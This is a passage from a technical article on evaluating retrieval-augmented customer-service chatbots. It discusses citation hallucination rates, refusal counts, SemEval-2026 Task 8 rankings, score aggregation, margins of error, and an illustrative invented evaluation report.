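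Web search made wrong references much rarer, but the models still often attributed details to sources that didn't contain them, partly because they couldn't open PDF files from their search results, while the judge could. Search didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, where its rate rose slightly from 33.5% to 35.6%.

The questions were deliberately hard and the models are no longer the newest, so these rates don't predict how often a current customer-service system would be wrong. The benchmark measures whether the cited source supports a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, a false claim passes if the source contains the same error, and claims without a citation aren't counted.

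The conversations do show how mistakes persist. On the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell over time, apparently because the questions became narrower. A phone company should therefore check whole conversations, counting a repeated false claim as one error and also recording how many turns it affected.

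Automatic checking still needs some human work. Two graduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten replies in around ten hours, or roughly five minutes a claim. The judge agreed with the students' joint labels on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A similar judge could work with private billing records, but the company would have to measure the judge's error rate again, because reading a tariff table is quite different from reading a research paper.

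### Counting false claims and refusals

The share of false claims and the share of replies with at least one false claim can differ a lot. If 5% of claims are false and errors occur independently, the chance that a reply with ten claims contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

In practice errors cluster, which lowers this figure. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports rates per claim and per answer, though for unsupported rather than false claims. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 on one dataset to 48.3% for Llama 3 8B on another. These answers more often contained isolated unsupported claims than had no support at all. Developers can track the rate per claim, but a customer who acts on one wrong sentence gains little from the nine correct ones, so a company should also know the rate per reply.

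Refusals need their own count because a system can avoid false claims by saying very little. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems with questions that their knowledge bases couldn't answer. Gemini answered 53 of 54, OpenAI's system 12, and CustomGPT.ai 9. On the other questions, Gemini and CustomGPT.ai gave similar numbers of wrong answers, 70 and 64 out of 3,000 each, so an evaluation without unanswerable questions would not have shown the main difference between them.

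Some of Gemini's 53 answers may have been true, since the model could have learned the facts in training. The paper counts such answers as violations because the system was supposed to rely on its knowledge base. CustomGPT.ai included citations in 11% of its refusals, which suggests that it was sometimes too cautious and declined to answer even though it had found usable evidence.

Testing whether a system declines when it should requires questions about real but obscure products as well as invented ones. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and research papers with real but obscure ones. Models declined more often when the item didn't exist, and tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure item to attempt an answer. For a phone company, a discontinued plan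 or a little-known roaming rule is probably a better test than a plan that never existed.

Once the evaluator has counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, the company can decide how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose these are the results for 100 questions that the knowledge base can answer:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 72 | 3 | 25 |

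Ordinary accuracy favours A. If we instead subtract $\lambda$ points for each wrong answer, A scores $80 - 15\lambda$ and B scores $72 - 3\lambda$, so B is better whenever $\lambda$ is above $8/12$, or about 0.67. This means B can be better even if a wrong answer does somewhat less harm than a correct one does good. A wrong answer about a contract or a roaming charge probably does much more harm than that.

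## Comparing systems and reporting the scores

Scoring a retriever takes much less work than running a whole system and judging its replies, but better retrieval scores don't always predict better replies. They often do when the retrievers differ a lot and the rest of the pipeline is simple, but they are a poor guide when comparing strong retrievers.

### Rankings in SemEval-2026 Task 8

The SemEval competition built on MTRAG-UN had three rankings. Task A ranked retrieval by nDCG@5, Task B ranked replies written from reference passages, and Task C ranked the full pipeline. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, describe the system that won Task A. Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, describe one that retrieved much less well. Here are their results with those of two other teams:

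| Team | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athanasiou and colleagues | 0.578 (1st of 38) | 0.770 (2nd of 26) | Outside the top three |
| Lupart and colleagues | 0.548 (2nd) | 0.512 (23rd) | 0.487 (20th of 29) |
| *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* | 0.545 (3rd) | Did not enter | 0.531 (15th) |
| Elchafei and colleagues | 0.427 | Did not enter | 0.324 |

The Sifei team used the same retrieved documents in both tasks, but came third on Task A and 15th on Task C. None of the top three teams on Task A reached the top three on Task C. The system with the weakest retriever in the table also gave the worst replies, so retrieval still mattered when systems differed widely in retrieval quality.

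The top three retrieval scores spanned only 0.033, so other differences could easily have decided the order on Task C. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* says that the team had little time for the generator and mostly followed the official prompt. The 5ting team, which placed third on Task C, combined reranking by a language model with measures to keep replies faithful (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *5ting at SemEval-2026 Task 8*).

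Unanswerable questions also changed the order of the systems. Task A covered only the 332 turns for which the knowledge base had at least part of an answer, while the reply rankings added 97 unanswerable ones, and a retrieval score can't measure how a system handles those. Lupart and colleagues blame their low reply rankings mainly on not having designed for such questions. Their Task C score would have been 0.562 instead of 0.487 if the scoring had ignored whether replies declined correctly. Athanasiou and colleagues similarly conclude that deciding when to answer limited the full pipeline more than retrieval coverage did.

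The organisers put more weight on retrieval. *SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Rosenthal, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the "compounding costs of retrieval errors" among its findings. Both views can be right, since a missed passage can ruin a reply even if the best teams would gain more from learning when to decline.

### How closely retrieval and reply scores are related

Comparing turns within one system avoids some of the differences between teams. Lupart and colleagues did this for turns with at least a partial answer. Retrieval scores had a correlation of 0.48 with RB_alg, which compares the response's wording with the reference response, and 0.41 with RB_llm, which uses an LLM judge for the comparison. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variation between turns, and part of the correlation may arise because both the retriever and the generator do better on easy questions. The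 correlation with faithfulness was only 0.08, as expected, since a reply can be faithful to poor passages.

Changing only the retriever is more informative. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Relevance* (not the tutorial of the same name mentioned earlier). They tested 15 retrieval set-ups with four report-writing pipelines. For each topic, they had a list of facts that a good report should contain. They measured how many of these facts appeared in the top 20 documents, and how many appeared in the report with a supporting citation.

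The table shows results for 19 complex topics. The last two columns give the share of facts covered by reports written with BM25, the weakest retriever, and with the retriever that found the most facts.

| Pipeline | Correlation across set-ups | Correlation across topics and set-ups | Weakest retriever | Best retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
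| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Retrieval score and report quality were most strongly correlated (0.83) for the pipeline that searched once, which is also the closest to an ordinary retriever followed by a generator. LangGraph did better with the best retriever than with the weakest, but across all 15 set-ups the quality of its reports had little relation to the retrieval score (a correlation of 0.16). Both correlations are uncertain because 15 set-ups are few and many share components. Even if the set-ups were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.54 to 0.94 for the single-search pipeline and −0.38 to 0.62 for LangGraph.

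The choice of retrieval measure mattered too. On the same complex topics, the correlation between report coverage and nDCG based on ordinary relevance labels ranged from −0.02 to 0.14 across topics and set-ups. This form of nDCG gives a retriever credit for finding five documents that all contain the same fact. On shorter questions, it did about as well as counting facts. Ordinary recall may therefore be enough for a question about one price, while a request with several parts calls for a measure of how many needs the retrieved pieces cover.

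Better retrieval doesn't always bring more information into the output. In a test with videos, Samuel and colleagues found that set-ups with better retrieval produced articles that were more accurate but covered slightly less. The correlations between retrieval quality and coverage ranged from −0.54 to −0.68. The researchers suspect that the model already had information about the events, which were major news stories.

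Results for conversations are also mixed. Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, ran eight retrieval methods on eight datasets. Their main results use Llama 3 8B as the generator, and results with the larger Gemma 3 27B agree. They scored retrieval by MRR@5, which scores each turn as 1 divided by the rank of the first correct piece, or 0 if none is in the top five. They scored replies by word overlap with the correct answer (F1). The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.87 on TopiOCQA, whose conversations change topic often, but −0.16 on DoQA, which covers cooking, travel and film forums.

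The negative correlation reported for DoQA is too weak to show that better retrieval hurts responses. With eight methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be distinguishable from zero, which it did on four of the eight datasets. The scores in the paper's results table give a correlation of 0.17 for DoQA instead of a negative one, but that is also too weak. All the methods also retrieved well on DoQA, with an MRR between 84.5 and 93.1 out of 100, so differences in retrieval could explain little of the variation in response quality. On TopiOCQA, MRR ranged from 6.1 to 25.1.

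The same experiments show that a system can retrieve equally well and still give much worse responses. Query rewriting did not change MRR on six datasets and barely changed it on the other two, but F1 fell on all eight, by 2.5 to 10.8 points. On CoQA, two methods that used summaries had nearly the same MRR, 67.6 and 68.0, but F1 was 48.6 for the one that gave the generator only summaries and 62.7 for the one that kept the full documents.

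One approach is to measure retrieval by its effect on the generator. Alireza Salemi and Hamed Zamani proposed a method for this, eRAG, in 2024. It gives the generator one retrieved piece at a time, scores each reply, and uses that score as the piece's relevance label. These labels should predict the quality of the final replies better than general relevance labels do, but they apply only to that generator. The method also undervalues pieces that are useful only together. For example, if the question is what year the director of Parasite was born, a passage that names the director would get no credit without a second passage giving the birth year.

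A team can use retrieval scores to rule out clearly weaker retrievers, then run the full system with the two or three that remain. The team should repeat the full run after changing the generator or the way the system searches.

### Combining scores into one number

A competition needs one number for its ranking, and each way of calculating it favours a different kind of system. A sum lets a strong measure make up for a weak one, as in FutureDial-RAG's combined score, where similarity can outweigh missing information. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest score. IBM used it for Tasks B and C, combining RB_alg, RB_llm and the faithfulness measure RL_F. Elchafei and colleagues scored 0.2488 on RB_alg, 0.2703 on RL_F and 0.6508 on RB_llm in Task C, which gives

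$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.2488} + \frac{1}{0.2703} + \frac{1}{0.6508}} = \frac{3}{4.019 + 3.700 + 1.537} = 0.3241.$$

An ordinary average of the three scores would be 0.390. Adding 0.1 to the best score would raise the harmonic mean by only 0.007, while adding 0.1 to the worst would raise it by 0.046. The harmonic mean therefore rewards a team more for improving its lowest score, which is sensible if all the measures are equally trustworthy.

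All three teams with published component scores did worst on RB_alg, which depends heavily on wording. The Sifei team scored 0.3841 on RB_alg, 0.7286 on RL_F and 0.5982 on RB_llm. With 0.1 more on RB_alg, its total would have risen from 0.531 to 0.587, just above the winner's 0.586. The same gain in faithfulness (RL_F) would have raised it only to 0.547. The team could therefore have climbed 14 places by writing more like the reference responses, without making its replies more faithful.

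The harmonic mean can also hide why a score changed. When the scoring ignored refusals, Lupart and colleagues scored 0.562 with their own retrieved passages and 0.527 with the reference passages, which they take as a sign of strong retrieval. However, the two metrics that compare replies with the reference response barely differed. RB_alg was 0.346 with retrieved passages and 0.359 with reference passages, and RB_llm was 0.833 and 0.828. Nearly all of the difference came from faithfulness, which was 0.804 with retrieved passages and 0.590 with reference passages. This means the replies matched the supplied text more closely, with no sign that they answered the questions better.

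KILT, a benchmark for tasks that need outside knowledge, dates from 2020 and uses a stricter rule. If $s_t$ is the ordinary score for the reply at turn $t$, then

$$\text{credit}_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if the system retrieved the reference evidence} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

KILT checks retrieval at the level of whole Wikipedia pages and requires the marked pages to rank at the very top. A dialog evaluator could instead require that the generator received all the necessary pieces.

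KILT's rule counts only turns where retrieval and reply both succeed. If each succeeds on 80 of 100 turns but both do on only 60, averaging the two rates gives 0.80, while KILT's rule gives 0.60. A correct reply scores zero if it came from memory or from an FAQ entry not marked as relevant, so gaps in the annotation lower scores more than under the other rules. A zero also doesn't show whether the retriever or the generator failed.

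Whatever rule is used to compare systems, readers need the separate scores and some idea of how high a good reply can score. On IBM's baseline list for MTRAG, the human reference responses scored 0.89 with reference passages and 0.81 with retrieved ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.60 and 0.53. GPT-4o's score with retrieved passages should therefore be compared with 0.81 rather than 1.

### How large a difference has to be

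A test set is a sample, and another sample of conversations would give somewhat different scores. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent turns, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The FutureDial-RAG baseline had a recall@1 of 0.225. On 808 turns, the 95% margin of error would be $1.96\sqrt{0.225 \times 0.775 / 808} \approx 0.03$, so the plausible range is roughly 0.20 to 0.25.

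Turns from the same dialog aren't independent, because a customer with an unusual plan may cause a retrieval failure at every turn. If each dialog has $m$ scored turns and the correlation between two of them is $\rho$, the margin of error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. The FutureDial-RAG data has about 2.2 turns per dialog that need knowledge, so with $\rho = 0.2$ the margin grows by only 11%. MTRAG has 777 turns with reference passages in 110 conversations, or about seven each, so the same correlation increases the margin by nearly 50%. Elser ranks a relevant passage first on 46% of these turns, and the margin on that figure would be 5 percentage points instead of 3.5. MTRAG-UN avoids the problem by testing one turn per conversation.

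Nobody has to guess $\rho$, because resampling whole dialogs takes the similarity between turns into account:

1. Draw dialogs at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original, allowing the same dialog to come up more than once.
2. Include every scored turn of each dialog, as many times as the dialog came up.
3. Calculate the score. To compare two systems, score both on the same draw and record the difference.
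4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Hard dialogs lower both systems' scores, so scoring both on the same draw of dialogs cancels much of that variation in the difference. The range accounts only for chance in which dialogs are in the test. It leaves out judge errors and random variation in the replies, so an evaluator should also run each system several times.

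Two of the systems that Cai and colleagues tested in 2025 had Inform rates of 0.145 and 0.147. If the measure covers about 890 turns, as the published numbers suggest, the second system succeeded on roughly two more turns than the first, and each rate has a margin of error of about 0.023. Comparing the systems turn by turn narrows the margin, but not enough to show that the second system is better. Even if they disagreed on only two turns and the second system succeeded on both, two equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided half the time. If they disagreed on 40 of every 890 turns, a difference of 0.002 would need about 43,000 turns to exceed its margin.

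IBM warns on the competition's page that teams with close scores can rank far apart. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* reports a distribution of turn scores that implies a margin of error of about 0.037 around the team's retrieval score of 0.545. That range includes the winner's 0.578, though comparing the two systems on the same turns would be more precise. The winner also searched with Elser, a retriever used to build the benchmark, so part of its lead may come from how annotators found relevant passages, a bias that more test turns wouldn't remove.

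### When a system optimises for the judge

A score can also be too high if the system used the same judge to choose its replies. For Task B, Bondarenko and colleagues had seven models answer every question, used GPT-4o-mini to score each reply for faithfulness, and submitted the highest-scoring reply to each question. The submitted replies scored 0.98 for faithfulness with the team's own judge and 0.93 in the organisers' evaluation.

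Some inflation is unavoidable when a system picks the reply with the highest of several imperfect scores. Suppose all seven replies have a true faithfulness of 0.80 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will average about 0.94 because it belongs to the reply with the largest upward error, even though that reply is no better than the others.

Selection may not explain the whole gap between 0.98 and 0.93. The team's RB_alg score was also higher than the organisers', 0.71 against 0.64, and RB_alg compares texts without using a judge, so the two evaluations probably differed in other ways too. The organisers' 0.93 may also be somewhat high if they again used GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the judges in the original MTRAG paper.

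On answerable questions, choosing replies with the judge instead of at random raised the overall score from 0.760 to 0.785 and faithfulness from 0.922 to 0.998. On underspecified questions, the judge-selected replies scored 0.367, below the best single model's 0.381. Bondarenko and colleagues explain that the judge sometimes chose a confident reply over one that asked for clarification.

IBM allowed each team only one run per task, so teams couldn't repeatedly adjust their systems to the official scores. They could still adjust them to a similar judge of their own, because RL_F needs no reference response and a team can calculate it for its test replies before submitting them. A company that tunes prompts against its own judge faces the same problem. It should use a different judge for the final evaluation and have people check a sample of the replies, including some where the two judges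 disagree.

### An example report

Suppose the phone company is considering a new retriever and will keep its current generator. A useful evaluation report would start with the test conditions. All details and results here are invented.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Test dialogs | 500 service dialogs from September 2026, with 1,080 answerable turns and 120 unanswerable ones |
| Knowledge base | Copy saved on October 1, 2026, with 6,200 pieces |
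| Retrieval | Searches with a rewritten question; the generator receives the top five pieces |
| Recall | Share of the reference knowledge found, averaged over answerable turns |
| Generator | Same model version, settings and prompt for both systems |
| Judge | Saved model version and prompt, not used in tuning; agreed with people on 91% of 300 claims |
| Fact check | Staff compared claims with billing records and official prices on the date of each reply |
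| Margins | 95%, from 10,000 resamples of whole dialogs |

The versions matter because the provider of a judge model may update it, and the new version may be stricter. The company would then need to rescore the old system's replies before comparing them with new ones. The saved knowledge base lets the company repeat the test after prices change.

| Measure | Sample | Old retriever | New retriever | Change and margin |
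|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 1,080 turns | 0.41 | 0.47 | +0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Recall@5 | 1,080 turns | 0.66 | 0.74 | +0.08 ± 0.03 |
| Recall@20 | 1,080 turns | 0.81 | 0.85 | +0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Recall@5, opening turns | 360 turns | 0.78 | 0.80 | +0.02 ± 0.04 |
| Recall@5, later turns | 720 turns | 0.60 | 0.71 | +0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Requested facts in the reply | 1,080 turns | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
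| The same, with reference knowledge | 1,080 turns | 0.79 | 0.79 | Same run |
| Coherence, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 200 replies | 4.2 | 4.1 | −0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Faithfulness | 1,080 turns | 0.91 | 0.92 | +0.01 ± 0.02 |
| False claims | About 600 claims | 7% | 6% | −1 ± 3 points |
| Replies with a false claim | 200 replies | 15% | 13% | −2 ± 6 points |
| Declined an answerable question | 1,080 turns | 6% | 5% | −1 ± 2 points |
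| Answered an unanswerable question | 120 turns | 30% | 38% | +8 ± 9 points |

The new retriever is clearly better, mainly on later turns, and customers get more of the facts they ask for. With reference knowledge, the share of requested facts they get would rise from 0.63 to 0.79, so further work on retrieval could still help. The report gives no good evidence that the company would mislead fewer customers, because the changes in false claims are well within their margins of error.

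The last row is the best reason to wait before switching. The new system may answer no more unanswerable questions than the old one, or as many as 17 percentage points more. A retriever that finds more plausible pieces could easily cause the generator to answer when it shouldn't. The company could first collect about 480 unanswerable turns, four times as many as it has now, which would cut the margin of error roughly in half.
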